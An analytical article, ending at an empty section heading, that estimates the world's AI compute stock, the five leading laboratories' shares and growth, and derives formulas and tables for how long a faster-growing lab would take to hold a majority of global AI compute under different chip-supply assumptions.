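# How long a faster-growing actor takes to reach a majority of the world's AI compute

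## AI compute shares and how fast the total is growing

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that companies build or use mainly for artificial intelligence. Developers need it for research, for training models, and for inference, which means running finished models for users. The world's supply has multiplied every year since 2022, and at least two laboratories seem to have increased their capacity even faster. A laboratory that kept this up would eventually have more than half of the total. How soon depends on its starting share and on how much faster it grows than everyone else. Nobody outside the companies knows either number exactly. Chip makers and laboratories disclose only partial information, which the research organisation Epoch AI has combined into estimates that cover most of the market.

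An actor with more than half of the world's AI compute has more than everyone else combined, so no alliance of its rivals could match it. That is why the one-half mark attracts attention, although a laboratory with 51% of the world's compute can train much the same models as it could with 49%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five best-supplied laboratories together at probably under half of the world total, but it presents this as a description of the market and doesn't treat crossing one half as dangerous. Whether any actor already has a majority depends on whether countries or companies are being compared. The United States is well past half, with 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 compared with about 10% for China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. No single company is near half.

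### Units and definitions

Capacity estimates are usually given in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of deliveries since 2022, divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The 8-bit format is a compact way of storing numbers that laboratories now use widely. By this measure, Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 H100e, Nvidia's B300 about 2.5 and Huawei's Ascend 910B roughly a third. Counting chips without this weighting would hide much of the growth, because each generation of chips is more powerful than the last.

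The unit is based on chip specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports a newer index in which the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while compute grew 2.6x. The distortion from using specifications matters less for shares, as long as an actor and its rivals use similar mixes of chips.

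The second measure is electric power, in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt figure can cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment (known as IT power), or the whole facility including cooling, which draws roughly twice as much as the chips. Newer chips also provide more compute per gigawatt. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 1 GW of IT power can run about 690,000 H100 chips, or about 480,000 of the newer GB200 chips, which together are worth 1.2 million H100e (own calculation). A laboratory that triples its power while buying newer chips therefore more than triples its compute.

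The installed stock is all the AI compute in existence at a given date, and additions are the compute that comes into service during a period. A growth factor is the number a quantity is multiplied by in a year, so 3x means it triples. The stock and additions can have different growth factors in the same year, and it is not always clear which one a published figure describes.

An actor's share of compute also depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those three, together with Meta and Oracle, held around 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips for the cloud company, whereas estimates of use count them for the laboratory. Google owned about a quarter of the world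 total, but its own AI laboratory uses less than that because the company rents much of it out and uses more for search, advertising and other products. Use can also shift between laboratories without anyone making new chips. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Use is more relevant to what a laboratory can train and run, but it is harder to estimate than ownership.

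### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were not yet running in data centers. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. The full delay between sale and operation can be longer, because a vendor such as Nvidia may record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler. About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. For a given estimate of a laboratory's compute, which is itself uncertain, the laboratory's share is about a third larger with the longer delay.

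The sales estimate covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and omits smaller ones, which makes the total somewhat too low. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes the total somewhat too high, though not by much because most of the stock is less than two years old. The estimate is best documented for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the compute and publishes the most information, and weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips. Counting data centers instead of sales would be an independent check, but so far only a partial one, because the survey of sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026.

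### World growth

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that the industry installed 2.7 times as much compute that year as in 2024. A tripling to 20 million H100 equivalents means that about 13 million were added in 2025 (own calculation).

Epoch AI's longer trend, which starts in 2022, is growth of 3.3x a year (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x), or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI presents this as the growth of the world's total computing capacity, but it fitted the trend to the compute sold in each quarter, which measures additions to the total. If additions grew by the same factor every year for many years, the total would eventually grow at about that rate too, but growth in additions has slowed. The compute sold per quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, when buyers rushed for the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown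 about 2.5x a year, a doubling every nine months, according to the analysis that Epoch AI published in October 2026.

The 3.3x growth rate is probably too high as a guide to the next few years, because it comes from a trend line that starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023. It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. The apparent further slowdown in the data is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recognised no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

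When additions slow, growth in the stock slows later. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times the 13 million H100e added in 2025, they come to about 33 million and raise the stock from 20 million to about 53 million, a growth factor of 2.7x (own calculation). The 2.6x that Epoch AI gave for compute capacity in November 2026 fits growth in either additions or the stock. A figure between 2.5x and 3x is therefore more defensible for current world growth than 3.3x, though a strong first year for Rubin could push it back up. Even at the lower end, shipments are large. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

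### What the five leading laboratories use

Estimates for individual laboratories are less current than the sales data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives figures for December 2025. It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and counts all the compute each used for research, training and inference.

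| Laboratory | Use in December 2025, median (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Share of 16 million operating (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of 16 million. They would be 51% of the total if only 12 million were operating, but that share is too high because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google, Meta and OpenAI (own calculation). No single laboratory has close to half under any of these estimates. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's share was probably 10% to 15%. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is much less certain than the ranking suggests, since their intervals overlap almost entirely.

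The evidence behind the five rows is very uneven. SpaceXAI's number is fairly firm because most of its chips sat in two well-studied data centers in Memphis. Anthropic's rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor with reasons to skew the figure, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. For DeepMind, Epoch AI started from Google's operating fleet of about 3.4 million H100e. Google's finance chief had said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served the cloud business. Epoch then guessed that DeepMind's models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the fleet. Epoch also guessed how Meta's compute was split between the laboratory and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and calls that estimate "pretty rough".

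The rows also count compute inconsistently. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Anthropic's total includes the compute behind those sales because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used this way, so its total leaves that compute out. Adding it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%.

### How fast the laboratories have grown

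OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. According to Epoch AI, it ended 2023 with about 0.2 GW, 2024 with 0.6 GW and 2025 with 1.9 GW, so its power roughly tripled each year. Adjusted for the chips of each period, those capacities convert to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e, a 17-fold rise in two years, or about 4x a year. Because the early figures are rounded, 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and 0.6 GW anything from 0.55 to 0.65 GW. Rounding alone means that OpenAI's power could have grown anywhere from 2.2x to 4.3x in 2024 (own calculation). Epoch also has to assume that the gigawatts refer to IT power, which it considers 90% likely. If they refer to whole facilities, OpenAI had considerably less compute in every year.

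A second method estimates OpenAI's compute from its reported spending on cloud services, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the power method's estimate. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, compared with about 386,000 from the power method. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5x in 2025 by the power method, but 3.2x by the spending method (own calculation).

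The world's operating stock also grew about 3.2x in 2025. The quarterly sales that Epoch AI lists through September 2024 add up to about 5 million H100e. Assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold, that was the operating stock at the end of 2024, compared with 16 million a year later. OpenAI's share therefore either rose from about 8% to 11% in 2025 or stayed flat at about 10%, depending on the method (own calculation). Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, while estimating a year-end figure from annual spending requires further assumptions. That preference seems right, but the finding that OpenAI, the best-documented laboratory, is outgrowing the world depends on a single year-end estimate for 2024, and the error ranges of the two methods overlap.

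There is less data on the other companies. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and DeepMind had 420,000, which would mean growth of 5.7x and 3.8x in 2025 (own calculation). Anthropic's 5.7x compares a 2024 figure based on spending with a 2025 figure based on power, so part of the increase may come from the change of method; its reported cloud spending rose only 2.7x between the two years. More recent spending data do suggest fast growth. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, and Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending is a poor guide to H100e, though, because the amount of computing power a dollar buys changes. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, but rental prices rose by about 30% in the first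 months of 2026.

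## How a difference in growth rates turns a minority into a majority

An actor's share of the world's AI compute rises whenever its compute grows faster than everyone else's. For a given starting share, the speed of the rise depends only on the ratio of the two growth factors. An actor that quadruples its compute while the others double theirs gains share as fast as one that doubles its compute while the others' compute stays the same.

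Calculating when the actor's share passes one half requires an assumption about how the others grow as the actor gets bigger. Under the fixed-rest assumption, the others keep growing at a constant rate, so world growth speeds up as the actor's share rises. Under the fixed-total assumption, the world total grows at a constant rate, so the others must slow down as the actor's share rises. Both assume that the actor's own growth rate stays constant, which may not be possible if chips are in short supply.

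### If everyone else keeps growing at the same rate

Let s be the actor's starting share, a its growth factor, and r the growth factor of everyone else combined. The actor's odds, meaning its compute divided by everyone else's, are easier to follow from year to year than its share, because the share's denominator includes the actor's own compute. An actor with 20% of the world's compute has odds of 20/80, or 0.25. The starting odds are s/(1 − s), and odds of 1 correspond to a share of one half.

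Each year the actor's compute grows by the factor a and everyone else's by the factor r, so the odds grow by the factor a/r, the growth ratio. After t years:

odds = s/(1 − s) × (a/r)^t

The actor reaches one half when the odds reach 1, which means that (a/r)^t has to equal (1 − s)/s. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides brings the exponent down, so that t × ln(a/r) = ln((1 − s)/s), and therefore:

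**years to one half = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln(a/r)**

The numerator depends only on the actor's starting share, and the denominator only on its growth ratio. An actor with 20% of the world's compute has to multiply its odds by four, from 1/4 to 1. With a growth ratio of 2, its odds double each year, so this takes two years. With a growth ratio of 1, the denominator is zero and the actor never reaches a majority.

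The formula treats all the others as a single block with a constant growth factor, but real rivals grow at different rates. Suppose half of the others' compute grows 3.5x a year and the other half 2x. The block grows 2.75x in the first year but 2.95x in the second, because the faster rivals now make up more of it (own calculation). The formula therefore gives too early a date if some rivals are growing quickly.

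### If the world total grows at a set rate

Let T be the growth factor of the world total, including the actor. The share is the actor's compute divided by the world's, so it grows by the factor a/T each year. After t years it is s × (a/T)^t, and setting that equal to 0.5 gives:

**years to one half = ln(0.5/s) / ln(a/T)**

This version is convenient because published estimates usually describe the world total rather than the total excluding one company. It also implies a growth rate for everyone else. For each unit of world compute at the start of a year, there are T units at the end. The actor has s × a of them, which leaves T − s × a for the others, who started with 1 − s. Their growth factor that year is therefore (T − s × a)/(1 − s), which falls as s rises.

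Dean (2025) used the same reasoning in *Compute Forecast*, an April 2025 supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean first estimated how much AI compute chip makers could supply, expecting two inputs to limit production: fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Within those limits, chip output could grow about 1.65x a year and chip efficiency 1.35x, so the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25x a year. Dean then projected that the leading company's share would grow 1.5x a year. Multiplying this by world growth gave 3.4x a year for the leader's compute. Because the leader's growth doesn't affect supply in this method, any compute it gains by raising its share would otherwise have gone to others.

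Everyone else's growth slows very little while the leader's share is small. Dean estimated that OpenAI had around 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and expected the largest two or three developers to have 15–20% each by the end of 2027. At those growth rates, everyone else's growth slows only from 2.19x to 2.11x a year over the three years (own calculation). If the leader's share kept growing 1.5x a year from 20%, it would pass 50% 2.3 years later, in the first half of 2030, though Dean's forecast ends well before then.

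### Epoch AI's 20% illustration

The best-known worked example is Epoch AI's from May 2026. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. As a deliberately naive illustration, it then assumed that the pair starts with 20% and quadruples its compute every year while the world total triples. Epoch AI calculated that the pair's share would double in about 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five.

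The fixed-total formula gives 2.4 years for the doubling, 3.2 years for passing one half and a share of 84% after five. With world compute set to 100 at the start, the years run as follows (own calculation):

| End of year | World | The pair | Everyone else | The pair's share | Everyone else's growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 2.75x |
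| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 2.64x |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 2.45x |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 2.10x |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 1.28x |

The assumption breaks in year six, when the pair would have 81,920 units in a world with only 72,900. It becomes hard to believe somewhat earlier because, with these growth factors, once the pair starts a year with more than two thirds of the total, everyone else has to end that year with less compute than they began it. Adding new chips can't reduce what the others have, so they would have to retire working chips or hand them over, as xAI did when it rented out Colossus 1. Epoch AI notes that long-term cloud contracts already commit much of the remaining compute, so taking it over could be difficult and expensive.

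For the first two years, everyone else's compute still grows more than 2.6x a year, while the pair's share rises from a fifth of the total to over a third. Rivals who watched only their own growth might not notice much.

Now suppose that everyone else keeps up the 2.75x of the first year. The first year is then identical, and the paths separate afterwards (own calculation):

| End of year | The pair's share | Points gained that year | World growth that year |
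|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | | |
| 1 | 26.7% | 6.7 | 3.00x |
| 2 | 34.6% | 7.9 | 3.08x |
| 3 | 43.5% | 8.9 | 3.18x |
| 4 | 52.8% | 9.3 | 3.29x |
| 5 | 61.9% | 9.1 | 3.41x |
| 6 | 70.3% | 8.4 | 3.52x |
| 7 | 77.5% | 7.2 | 3.63x |
| 8 | 83.4% | 5.9 | 3.72x |

The pair passes one half after 3.7 years, half a year later than with a fixed total, and has 62% after five years instead of 84%. Its share approaches 100% without reaching it, so the calculation still works in year six and every later year. However, chip makers have to deliver more and more. After five years the world has 36% more compute than in the fixed-total case, and world growth keeps rising towards the pair's 4x.

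So the choice of assumption modestly affects when the actor reaches a majority, but greatly affects what happens afterward. The effect on the date is bigger for actors that start further back, because the difference has more years to build up. With the same 4x and 3x growth rates, an actor starting from 10% needs 5.6 years if the total's growth rate stays fixed and 6.8 years if everyone else keeps growing at their first-year rate. Starting from 15%, the low end of Epoch AI's range for the pair, it needs 4.2 and 5.0 years (own calculation).

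The pair grows 33% faster than the world as a whole, which includes the pair, and 45% faster than everyone else in the first year (4 divided by 2.75). An easy mistake is to use the world's 3x as everyone else's growth in the fixed-rest formula, which gives 4.8 years instead of 3.7. That error is twice as large as the difference between the two assumptions.

### Which assumption fits the chip market

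The fixed-total assumption fits a market in which chip factories already run at capacity. Every extra chip one buyer gets then leaves one fewer for the others, so a lab that wants to outgrow the rest has to outbid them or order before they do. The fixed-rest assumption fits a market in which chip makers expand until they can fill every order. When a lab orders more chips in that market, manufacturers make more, and its rivals still get as many as they otherwise would.

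In late 2026 the market looks much more like the fixed-total case. On its 15 October earnings call, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia and AMD, said demand exceeds supply even after it has checked customers' finances, data-center construction and the availability of power (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). It also expects the market to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The company had a motive to say this, because fears about AI spending had just pushed down Asian chip shares.

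But others describe the same shortage. Jacobs, in *Broadcom sounds the alarm*, quotes a product director at Broadcom, which depends on TSMC's factories, who said that TSMC was reaching its production limits and had become a bottleneck for 2026. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that in early 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to be unable to meet demand fully for at least two more years. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were all moving to the same 3-nanometer process, which SemiAnalysis expected to run at over 100% of its effective capacity in the second half of 2026.

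Evidence on demand from AI users supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4x a year, while demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, grows around 10x. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as the number of tokens that Google processes, and Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. If the gap is even half that large, buyers will compete for chips for some time.

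The supply of AI compute can still grow somewhat during a shortage at TSMC, because AI chips share production lines with other products. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis expected AI to go from just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 to 86% in 2027, largely at the expense of smartphones. That alone would raise the output of AI chips by over 40% without any new factories. Moving a quarter of the smartphone production to AI would be enough for about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips, if there was enough memory to go with them. Those chips would provide roughly 3.5 million H100e, or a tenth of the compute that the world is likely to add in 2026 (own calculation). Once AI has 86% of the output, taking over the rest would increase AI chip output by only another 16%.

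Manufacturers are also expanding, as the fixed-rest assumption requires. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on capital investment in 2026. Its finance chief expects spending to keep rising in line with customer demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). By July the company needed 1.9 times as much new equipment as it had originally estimated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Orders from AI companies clearly lead to more production, but the arithmetic depends on how long that takes.

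Building new factories takes years. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, lists nearly 25 TSMC construction projects under way worldwide, including an additional 3-nanometer factory in Tainan. TSMC announced that factory on its October call, and it should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, more than a year after the announcement. Packaging can expand sooner. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware put TSMC's packaging capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. The same article mentions a possible price rise of up to 20% and waits of up to eight months for equipment, so packaging is also in short supply.

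The 2.1-fold increase in packaging capacity targeted for 2027 would probably only keep the world's new compute growing at roughly its current rate. Dean divides growth in packaging capacity by 1.2 to allow for designs that get harder to make each year, then multiplies by 1.35 for more efficient chips. For the 2027 target, this gives growth in new compute of about 2.4x (own calculation), close to the rate of about 2.5x a year that Epoch AI found since 2024. That would leave little extra supply for an actor that wants to speed up its growth.

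The errors in Dean's forecast are also a reason not to treat any supply limit as firm. Dean predicted that the world would make 11 million H100e in 2025, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply about 13 million. Dean also considered a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028, but wafers for 3-nanometer chips ran short in 2026.

Contracts make near-term supply even more rigid. Jacobs reports that many customers now sign multi-year agreements to reserve future output, some for three to four years. A laboratory whose cloud suppliers signed early has secured part of its growth. One that decides in 2027 to outgrow everyone else will find that others have already reserved many of the chips, so it may grow more slowly than assumed, even though the assumption of a fixed total still holds.

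World supply is probably close to fixed until about 2028 and follows demand after that. Epoch AI similarly argues that the leading laboratories can grow quickly without any acceleration in chip production while they have headroom, meaning compute that they don't yet use and could still take over. If the pair in the illustration grows within a fixed total for two years, and everyone else then returns to growing 2.75x a year, the pair passes one half after 3.6 years (own calculation). The two pure cases give 3.2 and 3.7 years, so uncertainty about the chip market moves the date by only a few months.

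### Times for other starting shares and growth ratios

Uncertainty about the growth ratio moves the date by years. With everyone else growing at a constant rate, these are the years an actor needs to reach one half (own calculation):

| Starting share | Growth ratio 1.1 | Growth ratio 1.25 | Growth ratio 1.5 | Growth ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 14.5 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
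| 30% | 8.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

An actor with 20% of the world's AI compute that grows 10% faster than everyone else needs more than fourteen years to reach a majority, which is longer than any current growth rate is likely to last. If it grows 50% faster, it needs less than three and a half years. Faster growth matters more here than a larger starting share. An actor with 10% and a growth ratio of 2 reaches half before an actor with 30% and a ratio of 1.25.

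The time to reach a majority is most sensitive to the growth ratio when the ratio is close to 1. The logarithm of a number slightly above 1 is about equal to the amount by which it exceeds 1 (ln(1.1) is about 0.1 and ln(1.05) is about 0.05), so halving a small lead in growth roughly doubles the time. Small leads are also the hardest to measure. An estimated growth ratio of 1.1 could reflect a real advantage that leads to a majority in the 2040s, or an error in estimating one year-end figure.

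Epoch AI's latest figure for growth in the world's AI compute is 2.6x a year, compared with 3x in the illustration. It estimates that compute spending grows 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Assuming that laboratories' capacity grows as fast as their spending, an actor that starts with 20% and grows 4x a year would pass one half after 2.1 years if the world total keeps growing 2.6x a year, or 2.4 years if everyone else keeps growing at their first-year rate. At 3x a year, it would need 6.4 or 7.6 years (own calculation). Both growth rates are plausible for a leading laboratory, and at the faster one a majority comes in about a third of the time.

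### Why the share follows an S-shaped curve

If everyone else grows at a constant rate, the faster-growing actor's share rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again as it nears 100%. Plotted against time, the share forms an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. The same curve describes how a type of organism with a constant growth advantage replaces its competitors in a population.

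The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount, ln(a/r), every year, so on that scale there is no S at all, only a straight line. The S appears when the odds are turned back into a share. Near a share of s, a small change in the share changes the logarithm of the odds by that amount divided by s × (1 − s). Turning this around gives the speed of the share:

**points of share gained per year = s × (1 − s) × ln(a/r)**

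The product s × (1 − s) rises from 0.09 at a share of 10% to 0.16 at 20% and a maximum of 0.25 at 50%, then falls symmetrically. A small actor gains few percentage points of share because its faster growth applies to little compute, and a very large actor gains few because the others have little share left to lose.

In the illustration with everyone else at 2.75x, the pair's share rises at a rate of 6.0 points a year at 20%, 9.4 points at 50%, and 6.0 points again at 80%. The curve is symmetrical, so the pair needs another 3.7 years to get from 50% to 80%. With a growth ratio of 1.5, going from 10% to 20% takes two years, while going from 40% to 50% takes one (own calculation). An actor that has taken years to reach a modest share can therefore be much closer to a majority than you would expect from its past gains.

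Between about 30% and 70% the curve is nearly straight, so a forecaster could add the same number of percentage points each year. Below 30% that method gives too late a date, because the annual gains are still increasing.

If the growth of the world total is fixed, the actor's share rises by s × ln(a/T) a year. Without the factor of (1 − s) that slows the S-curve, the share rises faster and faster until it reaches 100%. In the illustration, it is rising by 14 points a year when it passes one half. Past shares don't help decide which curve applies, because the two start out almost the same. An actor with 10% that grows 4x in a world growing 3x gains 2.9 points a year on either assumption (own calculation). OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was about as small, and the uncertainty in it is much larger than the difference between the curves.

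## Why fast world growth lets shares change quickly

The formula for the time to a majority contains the actor's starting share and its growth ratio, but not the growth of the world total. If every actor's compute tripled over the same period, no share would change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* similarly points out that if the US economy is eight times the size of the UK's and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the US economy stays eight times as large.

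The rapid growth of AI compute makes a majority easier to reach, because large growth ratios are much easier to achieve in a fast-growing market. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two laboratories grow 4x a year while everyone else grows 2.75x, a growth ratio of 1.45. If everyone else grew 3% a year, the laboratories would have to grow 50% a year to get the same ratio (own calculation).

### The same proportional lead is worth more

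Growth rates are easiest to compare as logarithms. An actor's logarithmic growth rate is the natural logarithm (ln) of its growth factor. An actor growing 4x a year has twice the logarithmic growth rate of one growing 2x, because it doubles twice a year instead of once.

Suppose an actor's logarithmic growth rate is always 25% above everyone else's. If the others grow 3% a year, the actor grows 3.8%. If the others grow 2.75x, the actor grows 3.5x. With k for the proportional lead (here 0.25) and r for everyone else's growth factor, ln(a/r) equals k × ln r, so the time formula becomes:

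**years to one half = ln((1 − s)/s) / (k × ln r)**

Starting from 20%, the actor needs about 188 years to reach a majority if everyone else's compute grows 3% a year, and about 5.5 years if it grows 2.75x a year. In both cases everyone else's compute doubles eight times before the actor catches up, but a doubling takes 23 years at 3% growth and about eight months at 2.75x (own calculation). Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, according to Forethought, so a country with the same lead would need about 240 years. The actor would need eight years if growth in everyone else's compute slowed to 2x a year, and almost 14 if it slowed to 1.5x.

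This assumes that leads scale with overall growth, which is only sometimes true. A laboratory that earns 25% more per chip than its rivals, and reinvests the same share of its earnings in chips at the same price, would have roughly this kind of lead, but one whose advantage comes from a single large contract would not. It is unclear from the data which is more typical. OpenAI's logarithmic growth rate in 2025 was about a third higher than everyone else's by Epoch AI's power-based estimates, but almost the same by the spending-based estimates (own calculation).

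### New chips soon outweigh old ones

If the world's stock of AI compute triples in a year, chips less than a year old make up two thirds of it at the end of that year. If the stock grows by a factor of T, the fraction is 1 − 1/T, which gives 62% at 2.6x, 50% at 2x and 9% at 1.1x. These figures ignore chip retirement, which would make them somewhat higher.

Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures match this, adding up to about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024, compared with about 20 million by the end of 2025. Chips sold in 2025 made up about two thirds of the total, and chips sold in 2024 and 2025 together about 92% (own calculation). The true shares are probably slightly lower, because the data start in 2022 and cover only Nvidia and Google before 2024.

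Old chips can lose most of their share of computing power while they are still running. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2022 to 21% at the end of 2024. Ampere's total computing power grew by about a tenth over those two years, but its share fell because the newer Hopper generation, which includes the H100, grew from almost nothing to 77% of the total.

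An actor's share of the stock therefore depends mostly on its recent share of additions. Suppose the world starts with one unit of compute and has T^t units after t years. The actor starts with s units and takes a constant fraction f of the additions, which come to T^t − 1. It then has s + f × (T^t − 1) units, and dividing by the world total gives its share:

**s(t) = f − (f − s)/T^t**

The actor's share starts at s and moves towards f, and the gap between the share and f shrinks by a factor of T each year. Two thirds of the gap closes in the first year if the world's compute triples, but only 9% closes if it grows by 10%.

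The actor reaches one half when T^t equals (f − s)/(f − 0.5). Take an actor that starts with 20% and gets 60% of all additions. Its gap has to shrink from 40 points to 10, so the world total has to quadruple. That takes 1.3 years at 3x growth and 14.5 years at 10% growth. Other shares of additions give these times from a starting share of 20% (own calculation):

| Share of additions | World stock must grow by a factor of | Years at 3x growth | Years at 2x growth | Years at 10% growth |
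|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 20.4 |
| 60% | 4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.9 |

An actor that takes exactly half of all additions gets closer and closer to a half share without reaching it.

No laboratory is near these shares of additions. If the world adds about 33 million H100e in 2026, 60% of that is about 20 million, as much as chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI took about 12% of the compute that came into service in 2025, or 10% by the spending method. OpenAI and Anthropic together took about 21% (own calculation, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and operation). If they kept taking 21% of additions, their combined share of the world total would level off at 21%, however fast the total grew.

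Fast growth also makes a majority easy to lose. If an actor with half of the world's compute stopped adding chips and the world total tripled in a year, its share would fall to 17%. If the total grew 10% instead, its share would fall to 45%.

### Why additions must pass half first

An actor's share of additions changes from year to year, and the averaging rule accounts for this. The actor's share of the stock is a weighted average of its starting share and its share of the additions in each later period. Each period's share is weighted by the fraction of the current stock added in that period, and the starting share by the fraction that existed at the start.

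To prove this, let W be the world's starting stock and A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ the additions in each later period. The actor starts with a share s and takes fractions f₁, f₂, …, fₙ of the additions. If chips neither retire nor change hands, its final share is:

**(sW + f₁A₁ + … + fₙAₙ) / (W + A₁ + … + Aₙ)**

This is a weighted average of s and the f values, because the weights W, A₁, …, Aₙ add up to the denominator. An average can't be larger than the largest value in it. So an actor that starts with less than half of the stock can't reach a majority unless it takes more than half of the additions in at least one period.

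In Epoch AI's illustration with a fixed total, the pair takes 30% of additions in the first year, 40% in the second, 53% in the third, 71% in the fourth and 95% in the fifth. Its share of the stock passes half early in the fourth year. The illustration stops working in the sixth year, because the pair would need 126% of additions (own calculation).

An actor's starting share matters little after a period of fast growth. The five largest cloud and technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total stock grew about eightfold over that period, so their starting share has a weight of only one eighth under the averaging rule. They must have acquired about 72% of the compute added. If they had owned nothing in early 2024 and acquired the same amount, they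 would still have owned about 63% of the total at the end of 2025 (own calculation).

### The speed limit

World growth also limits how quickly an actor can reach a majority. Suppose nobody else's stock shrinks. If the world starts with one unit of compute, the others keep at least their initial 1 − s units, so the actor needs at least 1 − s units to match them. The world total must then be at least 2(1 − s) units. It reaches that size after:

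**minimum years to one half = ln(2(1 − s)) / ln T**

In the table, an actor that starts with 20% of the world's AI compute and takes all of the additions reaches a majority in about 5 months if the world total grows 3x a year, 8 months if it doubles each year, and 4.9 years if it grows 10% a year.

The starting share has little effect on the minimum time. An actor that started with no compute would need the world total to double, which takes about 7.6 months at 3x annual growth. That is about two and a half months longer than an actor that started with 20% would need (own calculation).

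No laboratory could get close to this limit soon. To reach half in five months, an actor with 20% would have to quadruple its compute while everyone else received no new chips, and many customers have already reserved future production. When the market grows slowly, the actor would need at least several years to reach half, however much it paid for new chips. At today's growth rates, the minimum is only a few months, so in practice contracts and the cost of buying so many chips protect its rivals.

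### When existing chips change hands

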